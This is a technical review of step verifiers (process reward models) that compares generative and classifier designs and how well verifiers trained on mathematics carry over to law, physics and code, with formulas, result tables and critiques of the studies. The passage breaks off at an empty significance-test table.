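# Generative and Discriminative Step Verifiers Outside the Subjects They Were Trained On

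## The two kinds of step verifier and what transfer means

A step verifier is a language model that judges whether each step of a worked solution is correct. Another model, the solver, takes a problem in algebra, chemistry or law and writes out reasoning steps and then a final answer. Solvers make mistakes, so developers commonly sample many solutions to the same problem and keep the one that a verifier scores highest. They also use verifiers' scores as a reward when training solvers. Papers usually call step verifiers process reward models (PRMs), and most existing ones were trained only on mathematics.

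Developers commonly build a step verifier from a pretrained language model, called its backbone, in one of two ways. A step classifier (called a discriminative PRM in the papers) outputs only a number for each step. A generative step verifier writes out a check of each step in words and formulas, giving verdicts as it goes. The choice matters a good deal when someone moves a verifier to a subject it wasn't trained on, say from mathematics to medicine. Some parts of written checking, such as redoing a calculation or identifying what each step assumes, seem likely to carry over. But checking a dosage also takes some knowledge of pharmacology, and a written check may not help much if the backbone has the pharmacology wrong. Published comparisons disagree about which kind does better outside mathematics.

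### Why anyone checks the steps

A correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions by a dozen open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, they found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the higher rate on harder problems is a reason to check the steps as well as the answer.

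Step labels are also better for training. An outcome verifier gives one judgement on a whole solution, and the labels it learns from don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that such labels are least useful on hard problems, where most sampled solutions contain an error. In their experiments at OpenAI, a step verifier picked solutions to competition problems better than an outcome verifier did, and got 78.2% of the problems right when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each.

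Labellers conventionally stop at the first error because, according to Zheng and colleagues, it is debatable whether steps that build on it should count as correct. For example, if a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the next line may still follow logically from the wrong value.

### Where step labels come from

For PRM800K, the best-known set, Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. They mostly labelled solutions that the team's best verifier at the time rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

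Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates step labels automatically. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model, the "completer", finish it eight times. Under "soft" estimation, the step's label is the fraction of those continuations that reach the known answer. Under "hard" estimation, the label is 1 if any of them does, so a step with one success in eight gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1. Neither label measures whether the step is correct, because the completer can fail to reach the answer from a correct step or repair a bad step and reach it anyway. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a basic distinction between step verifiers that learn a step's "value", meaning its prospects of leading to the answer, and those that learn its correctness.

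The accuracy of such labels also depends on the completer's ability. *Athena* (2025) checked labels on 50 sampled problems and found that 78.2% were accurate with a weak completer and 83.4% with a strong one. Keeping only the labels on which both completers agreed raised accuracy to 94.1%.

A third source of step labels is a language model that reads the solution and identifies where it goes wrong. Most step labels outside mathematics come from this method, because it scales to any subject with an answer key. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to label about 84,000 solutions across 14 subjects, with the correct answer in its prompt. They checked a sample from 30 questions by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. They estimated that about three quarters of the whole set carries correct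 labels, compared with around 80% for PRM800K, which people labelled. When they removed both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the passed solutions fell from 83% to 7%. Because they removed the two together, we can't tell which mattered more, but a labeller that relies on the answer key isn't doing a verifier's job, which is to judge steps without one.

Agreement also varies by type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that answer questions by searching documents. On 50 solutions, its team's labels matched the labelling model's 84% of the time. In a second audit, by a frontier model, chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 for answer steps but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning.

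Even faultless labellers could disagree, because what counts as the "first wrong step" is partly a convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A verifier that learns the stricter convention should therefore flag errors too early by ProcessBench's standard. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this mismatch but does not test the explanation directly.

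### The four designs

A verifier judges either individual steps or the whole solution, and it gives its judgment either as a number or in writing, which makes four designs. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) describes all four in one notation. Let $x$ be a question together with a solution of $T$ steps, and let $x_{1:t}$ be the question with only the first $t$ steps. The outcome label $y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and the step label $z_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is correct and 0 if not.

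An outcome classifier (dORM in the papers) reads the whole solution and outputs one number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between that number and the label:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The penalty is small when the output is close to the label and grows without limit as the output approaches the wrong label. For a correct solution, the penalty is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.30 for an output of 0.1.

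A step classifier (dPRM) applies the same loss at every step up to $T'$, the first wrong one, or up to the last step if none is wrong:

$$\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \ell\big(f(x_{1:t}),\, z_t\big)$$

This leaves one number per step, and choosing between solutions takes one number per solution. The usual rule is the minimum, on the idea that a solution is as good as its worst step:

$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{t}\, f(x_{1:t})$$

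*Math-Shepherd* (2023) scored a solution by its lowest step score, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still does. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead, which slightly disfavours long solutions, and others take the average or just the last step's score. The choice seems to matter little, since Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. It also matters little whether the step score comes from an added output layer or from the probability of a label word such as "+", and a model that writes no check counts here as a classifier either way.

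A generative outcome verifier (gORM) writes a verification chain, a passage of text that examines the solution, and ends it by answering "Yes" or "No" to the question whether the answer is correct. It learns by ordinary next-word prediction on example chains $v_1, \dots, v_L$:

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(v_i \mid x, v_{<i})$$

Nobody has a large stock of expert-written verification chains, so developers have a strong model write them and keep only those whose verdict matches the known label. This method, called consensus filtering, checks the verdict but not the reasoning, so a chain whose verdict is a coin flip passes half the time.

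To score a solution, the verifier writes $M$ separate chains. For each chain the developer reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the final word, normalises them so that they sum to one, and averages the result over the chains:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p_m(\text{Yes})}{p_m(\text{Yes})+p_m(\text{No})}$$

A generative step verifier (gPRM) works the same way except that its chain gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one, and ends with "Yes" only if every step passed. Consensus filtering is stricter here because every step verdict has to match its label. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, training on 65,000 chains that matched on every step produced a better verifier than training on 128,000 that matched only on the outcome. The score comes from the final "Yes" or "No" rather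 than from a minimum over step scores.

Trained generative verifiers date from 2024, when *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues) introduced the outcome version. In one example, two streaming services cost \$10 *each* and the solver missed the "each". A classifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999, and the generative verifier gave it 0.0015.

### One wrong step, two verifiers

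Take a small physics problem. A solid cylinder starts from rest and rolls, without slipping, down a ramp 3 metres high. How fast is it moving at the bottom, with gravity at 10 m/s²? A solver writes three steps:

1. Each kilogram of the cylinder loses 10 × 3 = 30 joules of potential energy.
2. All of this becomes energy of forward motion, so ½v² = 30.
3. Hence v² = 60, and v is about 7.7 m/s.

Step 2 is wrong because a rolling cylinder also spins, and in a solid one the spin takes a third of the energy. The right equation is ¾v² = 30, which gives about 6.3 m/s. The arithmetic is fine throughout, so only someone who knows about rotation will catch the error.

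Here is what the two kinds of step verifier might output. All the numbers and the wording are invented for illustration.

| | Step classifier | Generative step verifier, chain 1 | Generative step verifier, chain 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.97 | "The energy lost per kilogram is gh. Correct." | "The energy lost per kilogram is gh. Correct." |
| Step 2 | 0.31 | "The cylinder also spins, so some energy goes into rotation. Incorrect." | "Energy is conserved and nothing slips. Correct." |
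| Step 3 | 0.42 | (stopped at step 2) | "The root of 60 is about 7.7. Correct." |
| Final word | none | Yes 0.018, No 0.882 | Yes 0.855, No 0.045 |
| Score | 0.31 (minimum) | 0.018 / 0.900 = 0.02 | 0.855 / 0.900 = 0.95 |

The classifier's score for the solution is 0.31. Multiplying the step scores would give 0.13, taking the last would give 0.42, and averaging would give 0.57, which passes if the cut-off is 0.5. The choice of rule can therefore matter for one solution even when it hardly matters over thousands. For the generative verifier, suppose that two more chains catch the error and score 0.04 and 0.03. The average over the four chains is (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.26.

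Chain 4 reads as smoothly as chain 1. The other three chains outweigh it in the average only because they mention rotation. If the backbone lacked this piece of physics, all four chains might resemble chain 4, and the solution would score 0.95, far worse than the classifier's 0.31. Scores this extreme are realistic, since the probabilities of "yes" and "no" tend to cluster near 0 and 1, as Khalifa and colleagues note.

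### How researchers measure a verifier

One measure of a verifier is how well it finds the first error. With a classifier, the predicted error is commonly the first step that scores below 0.5, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must find the first error, and its accuracy on sound ones, where it must accept the whole solution. A verifier that finds the error in 60% of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. One that accepts everything scores 0. Lee and colleagues also report an F1, but theirs measures accepting or rejecting whole solutions, so the two figures are not comparable.

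The other common measure is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions, keeps the one with the highest verifier score, and counts how often its final answer is right. The baseline is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer and needs no verifier. Suppose five attempts at the cylinder problem give 7.7 three times, with verifier scores of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.25, and 6.3 twice, with scores of 0.81 and 0.74. Majority voting picks 7.7, and best-of-5 picks 6.3. Weighted majority voting, a hybrid of the two, adds up the scores behind each answer, here 0.84 for 7.7 and 1.55 for 6.3, and also picks 6.3. Papers use these terms loosely, and most of what Khalifa and colleagues report as best-of-N is weighted majority voting.

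Best-of-N has two weaknesses as a test of how well a verifier checks steps. It scores only final answers, so a verifier gets full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. It also depends on the solver, because no verifier can pick a correct solution when none of the N is correct.

Six test sets come up repeatedly:

- ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad, in which experts marked the first error.
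- MMLU-Pro has college-level questions with ten answer options in 14 subjects, among them physics, law, health and history.
- GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems.
- MedQA has medical questions.
- LEXam has legal ones.

Of these, only ProcessBench has expert labels on the steps. Elsewhere, experimenters usually have to use final answers, so tests of step verifiers in law or medicine mostly measure which answer the verifier chooses.

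### General skill or inherited knowledge

One hypothesis is that checking is a general skill. Verification training would teach habits that work in any subject, such as recomputing a result, identifying a step's assumptions or trying a simple case. If so, training a verifier on mathematics should improve its judgement in other subjects, including ones the backbone knows poorly.

The rival hypothesis is that a verifier's judgement comes from its backbone's knowledge of the subject. If so, training mainly teaches it the format of a check and when to label a step "incorrect". The verifier should then fail on problems the backbone cannot solve, however much verification training it has had, and should tend to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

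Both accounts can be partly true. In the cylinder problem, a good habit might prompt the question "where else could the energy go?", but answering it takes physics. The accounts make different predictions about subjects where the model is weak, so those subjects can help distinguish them. Much of the other evidence fits both. For instance, Liu and colleagues report that how well a model reasons is closely related to how well it judges when prompted as a generative verifier, especially in mathematics and coding. Inheritance predicts this relationship, but so does a general skill that stronger models have more of.

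If generative verifiers beat classifiers on a subject neither was trained to verify, such as physics, that would be only weak evidence that they transfer better. Both start from a backbone with the same knowledge, and writing may just let the generative verifier use knowledge of physics it already had.

The term "out-of-domain" hides this problem because it can describe tests on subjects already in the model's training data. Khalifa and colleagues trained their verifier on 1,000 verification chains, all in mathematics, and call physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and problems from LiveCodeBench out-of-domain. That is true of the verification training, but the backbone is a general-purpose language model whose pretraining text surely included plenty of physics and code. Lightman and colleagues used a similar phrase for recent Advanced Placement exams, taken by American high-school students,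 because the exams appeared after their model's pretraining data. Their step verifier scored 80.0% in chemistry, against 71.7% for majority voting, but the backbone had already been trained on chemistry, though not on those questions. Lee and colleagues tested verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro on MedQA and LEXam, which are new test sets but cover subjects close to familiar, since MMLU-Pro already includes health and law.

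In practice, a subject is out-of-domain for a verifier if the verifier's own verification training included nothing from that subject, even if the backbone saw it in pretraining. Success on such a subject is useful to anyone deploying the verifier, but both hypotheses predict it wherever the backbone is competent. To separate the hypotheses, experimenters need a subject the backbone handles badly. Because these models are pretrained on a large share of the web, experimenters have to find such a subject by measuring the backbone's own accuracy, or create the gap in knowledge themselves.

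## Step classifiers trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects

The simplest transfer test is to use a step classifier trained only on mathematics to choose between solutions in another subject. Zeng and colleagues found that such classifiers add almost nothing in law, history or philosophy. But in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a mathematics-trained classifier chooses between computer programs about as well as one trained on code.

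A classifier that moves to a new subject usually meets other new things as well. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift between training and use:

- In a response shift, the solutions come from a solver with an unfamiliar style. Llama models, for instance, tend to write a few tidy steps, while Qwen models write at length and go back over their work.
- In a question shift, the problems are harder than those in training, or worded differently, but the subject is the same.
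- In a domain shift, the subject itself is new.

A change in the question format or the solver can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the subject stays the same. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts. So a mathematics-trained classifier that fails on law questions may be failing because of the subject, the question format or the solver.

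### Five classifiers, fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues drew about 150 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, write the solutions. They ran weighted majority voting with five step classifiers trained on mathematics, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. Other teams had built Math-Shepherd, Math-PSA, RLHFlow-Deepseek and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. Zeng and colleagues trained the fifth, LlamaPRM800K, on the human labels in PRM800K. All five have backbones of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

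The table shows the results with 16 solutions per question. The last column is for VersaPRM, which is LlamaPRM800K trained further on the 84,000 labelled solutions from all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting (%) | Average gain of the five (points) | Lowest and highest gain | VersaPRM's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 58.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 to 4.8 | 6.5 |
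| Chemistry | 58.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Business | 61.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Economics | 62.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Other | 55.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Health | 63.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 to 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 1.0 | 4.6 |
| History | 49.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 1.5 |
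| Engineering | 51.7 | 0.1 | −1.0 to 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 4.3 |

The classifiers helped in physics as much as in mathematics, and about half as much in chemistry. The average gain was half a point or less in ten of the other eleven subjects.

Weighted majority voting hides some of the classifiers' failure on other subjects. If a classifier gave every solution the same score, weighted majority voting would become plain majority voting, so an uninformative classifier does little harm under this rule. Best-of-N can do worse than majority voting when the classifier is uninformative. Under best-of-N, the mathematics-trained classifiers failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics, even in the group of subjects that includes physics and chemistry.

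The change of subject, rather than the question format or the solver, probably explains most of the difference between the mathematics row and the law row. The mathematics questions have the same multiple-choice format, and the same Llama model wrote their solutions, yet the classifiers still gained 1.7 to 4.8 points on them.

The gap is widest in law. In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues credit Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM with a gain of 1.3 points in law, but their full results show that Math-Shepherd gained 1.3 points and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM only 0.35. The error hardly matters, because 1.3 points on 145 law questions is about two questions. VersaPRM gained 7.9 points, which is eleven or twelve questions. It has the same backbone as LlamaPRM800K and outputs its scores in the same way, so neither the backbone nor the scoring method prevents a step classifier from being useful in law.

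VersaPRM might have learned only the format of MMLU-Pro questions, since it was trained on other questions from the same set. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training one classifier on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both training sets used the same question format and solutions from the same solver. The classifier trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too. This is a better test of domain shift than the main comparison, and it supports the view that the subjects in the training data matter.

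Another variant was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained directly on the multi-subject data, without training on PRM800K first. It did worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about as well in the other subjects. PRM800K therefore apparently gave VersaPRM no advantage in those subjects, at least once the classifier had examples from them. One would expect some advantage if verification training on mathematics taught a general checking skill.

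The backbone may also affect how well a classifier transfers to other subjects. Two of the five classifiers, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K, were both trained on PRM800K, but the first has a backbone specialised in mathematics and the second a general-purpose one. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained more in mathematics (4.8 points against 3.0) but less in the nine subjects furthest from it (0.4 against 0.9). This pattern would be expected if a verifier's ability to judge steps came from its backbone, though the half-point difference amounts to only six of some 1,300 questions. After training on the multi-subject data, the mathematical backbone again did worse than the general one, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its limited general knowledge.

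### From mathematics to code

Chen and colleagues trained a pair of step classifiers from Qwen2.5-72B. They trained the first on mathematics solutions from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, keeping only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. They trained the second on solutions to programming problems, with step labels from a language model.

They tested both classifiers on four sets of programming tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ ask for short functions, LiveCodeBench has competition problems, and BigCodeBench depends on knowledge of software libraries. Three solvers attempted each task. The two Qwen2.5-Coder models made eight attempts each, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, made four. Each classifier then chose among each solver's attempts by best-of-N. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved with majority voting, then the mathematics-trained classifier,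 then the code-trained one.

| Solver | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.5 / 86.0 / 84.2 | 73.7 / 77.3 / 78.6 | 15.6 / 22.6 / 18.7 | 50.7 / 54.2 / 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.8 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 77.6 / 78.8 / 78.4 | 28.2 / 30.3 / 29.7 | 59.4 / 60.1 / 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 86.8 / 89.6 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 76.2 / 79.6 | 40.1 / 41.9 / 41.9 | 54.6 / 54.2 / 53.1 |

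The mathematics-trained classifier beat majority voting in eleven of the twelve cells, with an average gain of 2.7 points over all twelve. The code-trained classifier's average gain was 1.8 points. The mathematics-trained classifier scored higher than the code-trained one in eight cells, tied in two and scored lower in two, both on MBPP+. Its gain over majority voting shrank as the solvers improved, from 4.7 points with the smallest solver to 2.4 with the 32-billion-parameter coder and 1.1 with QwQ, although it had only four attempts to choose from with QwQ.

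Chen and colleagues then asked whether the classifier looks for the same things in both subjects. They ran each response $s$ through a reference model $F$ and computed, for every weight $\theta_i$ in it,

$$A_i(s) = \left|\,\theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

This value roughly measures how much that weight matters when the model processes the response. The values for all the weights form a vector, and two responses are similar if their vectors point in similar directions. Ordinary mathematics and code responses had a similarity of 26.75. Using the classifier to select only the mathematics responses raised it to 29.07, selecting only the code responses raised it to 29.42, and selecting both raised it to 30.95. Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifier selects responses with similar underlying patterns in the two subjects, and they show an example in which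 it gives high scores to passages where the solver rethinks its approach.

The similarity may rise only because the selected responses are more typical. If the classifier were picking out one shared pattern, selecting responses in both subjects should raise the similarity by at least as much as the two separate selections combined. The separate selections raise it by 2.3 and 2.7 points, a total of 5.0, but the joint selection raises it by 4.2. Even if the classifier does prefer a shared pattern, that wouldn't show that it checks the steps for errors. Solvers that reconsider their work are probably right more often in both subjects, so a classifier that rewards reconsidering could do well on code without detecting any bugs.

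### Why the two results disagree

Code may be more similar to mathematics than law is. The gains in physics and chemistry fit this idea, but computer science gained only half a point and engineering almost nothing. The kind of work a question requires may matter more than its subject. Solving a programming task requires a chain of deductions, as a proof does, whereas many multiple-choice computer science questions require recalling facts about systems. Business did better than computer science, and many of its questions are mostly arithmetic.

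The baselines differ too. Majority voting works well on multiple-choice questions because independent attempts can land on the same letter. Two correct programs rarely look alike, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they counted votes. In their results, voting improved on a single attempt by only about two points, which made it easier for a classifier to beat. But they selected solutions by best-of-N, which is the harsher rule and the one under which mathematics-trained classifiers lost to majority voting in physics and chemistry.

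Comparing mathematics-trained classifiers with ones trained on the subject being tested avoids both problems. In law, the average gains are 0.5 points with mathematics-trained classifiers and 7.9 with law-trained ones. In code, they are 2.7 points with mathematics-trained classifiers and 1.8 with code-trained ones. The disagreement therefore remains, unless the code-trained classifier was a poor one. It may well have been, because its labels came from a language model, and such labels are noisy, as Lee and colleagues point out. A better code-trained classifier might have outperformed the mathematics-trained one.

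A third difference, the backbone, may matter as much as either of these. The classifier that did well on code has a backbone of 72 billion parameters, around nine times the size of those that failed on law, and this backbone, Qwen2.5-72B, presumably contains a great deal of programming knowledge. Chen and colleagues compared seven backbone sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only on mathematics, where accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then levelled off. Neither team tried a large mathematics-trained classifier on law, or a small one on programming tasks, so their results do not separate the effect of the subject from that of the backbone. Both teams also changed the questions and solvers along with the subject, as did Khalifa and colleagues when they used a mathematics-trained classifier as a baseline on physics and code.

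### Training on whether a step follows

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, attribute step classifiers' weak results outside mathematics to what they are trained to judge. An ordinary step classifier learns to judge whether each step is correct, which in law or medicine depends largely on facts. They trained a classifier, also called ContextPRM, to judge whether each step follows from the one before, hoping that this skill would be the same in every subject.

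They changed two things. The first was the input. To judge step $S_i$ of a solution to question $Q$, an ordinary classifier reads the question and everything up to that step. ContextPRM reads the question, the previous step and the current one, with markers to show which is which:

$$\text{ordinary: } (Q, S_1, \dots, S_i) \qquad\qquad \text{ContextPRM: } (Q, S_{i-1}, S_i)$$

For the first step, the context is the question. A six-step solution becomes six training examples. In the cylinder problem, ContextPRM would score "v² = 60" given only the question and "½v² = 30". It should classify the step as correct because the algebra follows, and would have to detect the missing rotation one step earlier.

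For the second change, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, relabel VersaPRM's training solutions. A step now counted as bad if it misread the problem, didn't follow, led away from the solution, or contained a factual or calculation error. The new labels were much stricter, marking an error in 25% of the solutions that had none under the old labels, and an earlier first error in 57% of those that already had one. Because factual errors still count, the labels don't measure logic alone.

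Like VersaPRM, ContextPRM is a step classifier that starts from LlamaPRM800K. On the nine MMLU-Pro subjects furthest from mathematics, its scores were 6.5 points above majority voting when it was used for weighted voting, and 6.3 points above when it was used for best-of-N. In the same weighted-voting test, VersaPRM gained 2.2 points and the mathematics-trained classifiers about 0.5. Zeng and colleagues had measured a gain of 3.3 points for VersaPRM on these subjects, but they used 16 solutions per question and the newer test had up to 128 available, which may account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues single out philosophy and history as subjects with large gains under best-of-N. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM, perhaps because mathematical steps often use results from several lines back, which are not in its input.

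On the nine subjects, the new input alone added 1.1 points over VersaPRM and the new labels alone added 0.8, but the two together added 4.3. The combined gain is therefore unlikely to be due only to GPT-4o-mini being a better labeller than the Llama model it replaced.

At least part of step classifiers' weakness outside mathematics seems to come from what developers train them to predict, because a new input format and new labels shouldn't have helped this much if the classifier head were the cause. This conclusion applies only to subjects the classifier has seen. ContextPRM was trained on all 14 subjects, with solutions from the same solver as in the test, so by Liu and colleagues' distinction the test involved new questions but no domain shift or response shift.

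A side experiment in *ContextPRM* comes closer to a transfer test. It trained separate classifiers on single subjects, starting from LlamaPRM800K each time, and tested each classifier on all the subjects. The subject changed while the solver and question format stayed fixed. Training on psychology gave an average gain of 3.6 points over majority voting, philosophy 3.4, health 2.9, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. The first three gains exceeded the 2.7 points of VersaPRM, which had been trained on every subject. A step classifier can therefore be useful in subjects absent from its verification training, at least when that training includes a subject other than mathematics.

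It is less clear what these classifiers carried over. *ContextPRM* argues that classifiers learn a transferable skill from logic-heavy subjects but not from fact-heavy ones. However, it counts history as fact-heavy when explaining why training on it helped so little, and as logic-heavy when explaining why its own model does well on it. The paper also didn't train single-subject classifiers with the ordinary input and labels, which would have shown whether the new training target was responsible.

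The worked examples in *ContextPRM* suggest that judging steps still depends heavily on factual knowledge. In one, a solution states that biotin is needed to break down fatty acids (the right vitamin is riboflavin). ContextPRM gave the step 0.01 and VersaPRM gave it 0.98. The step is a plain factual claim, and catching the error takes some knowledge of biochemistry. In another, a man gets into a fight with a group of three friends at a football game, one of whom hits him with a bottle, and he sues the one who threw the first punch. The solution argues that he must lose because he can't prove who swung the bottle. It overlooks the rule that people acting in concert are liable for one another's acts, but the argument follows smoothly from the question to anyone who doesn't know that rule. Both verifiers gave the faulty step 0.98.

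## Generative and discriminative verifiers trained on mathematics and compared on physics, code and tables

Khalifa and colleagues built a step classifier and a generative step verifier from the same backbone, trained both only on mathematics, and compared them in other subjects. The generative verifier, ThinkPRM, led by 8 percentage points on physics (about seven questions) and by 4.5 on programming (about nine problems). The two verifiers also differ in ways other than whether they generate text.

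### A thousand chains against 712,000 labels

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a model with 32 billion parameters, write chains of reasoning that checked every step of solutions from PRM800K. They applied consensus filtering to the verdict on every step, dropped chains longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and stopped at 1,000 chains. These cover about 8,000 step labels and are split almost evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. Their main base model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had already trained on long reasoning from its much larger R1 model.

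DiscPRM, the classifier compared with ThinkPRM, has the same backbone but was trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. DiscPRM's score for a solution is its score for the last step, whereas ThinkPRM's is the probability of "yes" at the end of its chain of thought.

The physics test used the 86 physics questions in GPQA-Diamond, with solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The code test used 200 LiveCodeBench problems, with solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In physics, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply at 32 solutions per question, and ThinkPRM finished 8 points ahead. On code, ThinkPRM finished 4.5 points ahead. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing classifier trained on many more labels, also did badly on code.

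Khalifa and colleagues' conclusion that classifiers are fragile when the subject changes seems too general. Chen and colleagues' mathematics-trained classifier, whose backbone is about five times the size of ThinkPRM's, did well on LiveCodeBench with solutions from the same coding model.

Some of the classifier's fall in accuracy at 32 solutions may be noise. The experimenters chose answers by weighted majority voting, so each answer's share of the total score should settle as solutions accumulate, and accuracy should level off rather than drop.

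They also sorted the physics questions into four difficulty levels, based on how often the solver got each one right in 32 attempts. ThinkPRM's advantage was on the three harder levels, and they attribute this to its reasoning. But the levels average only about 21 questions, so one question can move a level's score by nearly 5 points. The levels also measure difficulty for a 32-billion-parameter solver, and don't show how ThinkPRM does on questions its own backbone can't answer.

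### What the backbone could already do

ThinkPRM's backbone can check solutions when prompted, without any verification training. Khalifa and colleagues found that training on the 1,000 chains raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench from 72.8 to 87.3 and from 67.8 to 85.7.

Part of this gain is a matter of format. Before training, the model gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of the solutions, because it looped, ran out of room or started solving the problem itself. After training, the share was about 2%. Rewording the prompt to ask for the first wrong step raised the untrained model's scores to 77.7 and 76.6, an improvement between a third and a half as large as the gain from training. The smallest backbone, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.0 to 76.3 on one of the two parts. It could probably already do most of the checking and learned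 to finish with a verdict, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach it that much mathematics.

All of these figures are for mathematics. When Khalifa and colleagues discuss physics and code, they compare ThinkPRM only with classifiers and don't say how much it improved on its untrained backbone. ThinkPRM's lead over DiscPRM could therefore come entirely from knowledge and reasoning the backbone already had.

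When ThinkPRM was trained on 65,000 chains instead of 1,000, it got better at choosing solutions to mathematics problems but somewhat worse on the out-of-domain tasks. This also suggests that verification training on mathematics doesn't teach a general checking skill. If it did, the extra training should have helped in physics and code, or at least done no harm.

The same result raises a problem for the main comparison. If a lot of mathematics training hurts a verifier on other subjects, DiscPRM may have been hurt by the amount of its training rather than by being a classifier, since it had roughly 90 times as many labels as ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM also stayed close to its backbone because it was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Khalifa and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 solutions, but reported their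 results only on ProcessBench. Testing the lightly trained ones on the physics questions would have been an easy and useful check.

### Seven questions and nine problems

Eight points on 86 questions is 6.9 questions, and 4.5 points on 200 problems is exactly nine. Whether leads of this size could be luck depends on how often the two verifiers' choices differ in correctness. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only ThinkPRM gets right and $c$ the number that only the classifier gets right. Questions on which both succeed or both fail tell us nothing about which is better. If the verifiers were equally good, each remaining question would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, would be

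$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. The leads give $b - c$ as 7 in physics and 9 in code, but they don't determine the total, $b + c$.

| Test | Only ThinkPRM right | Only the classifier right | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
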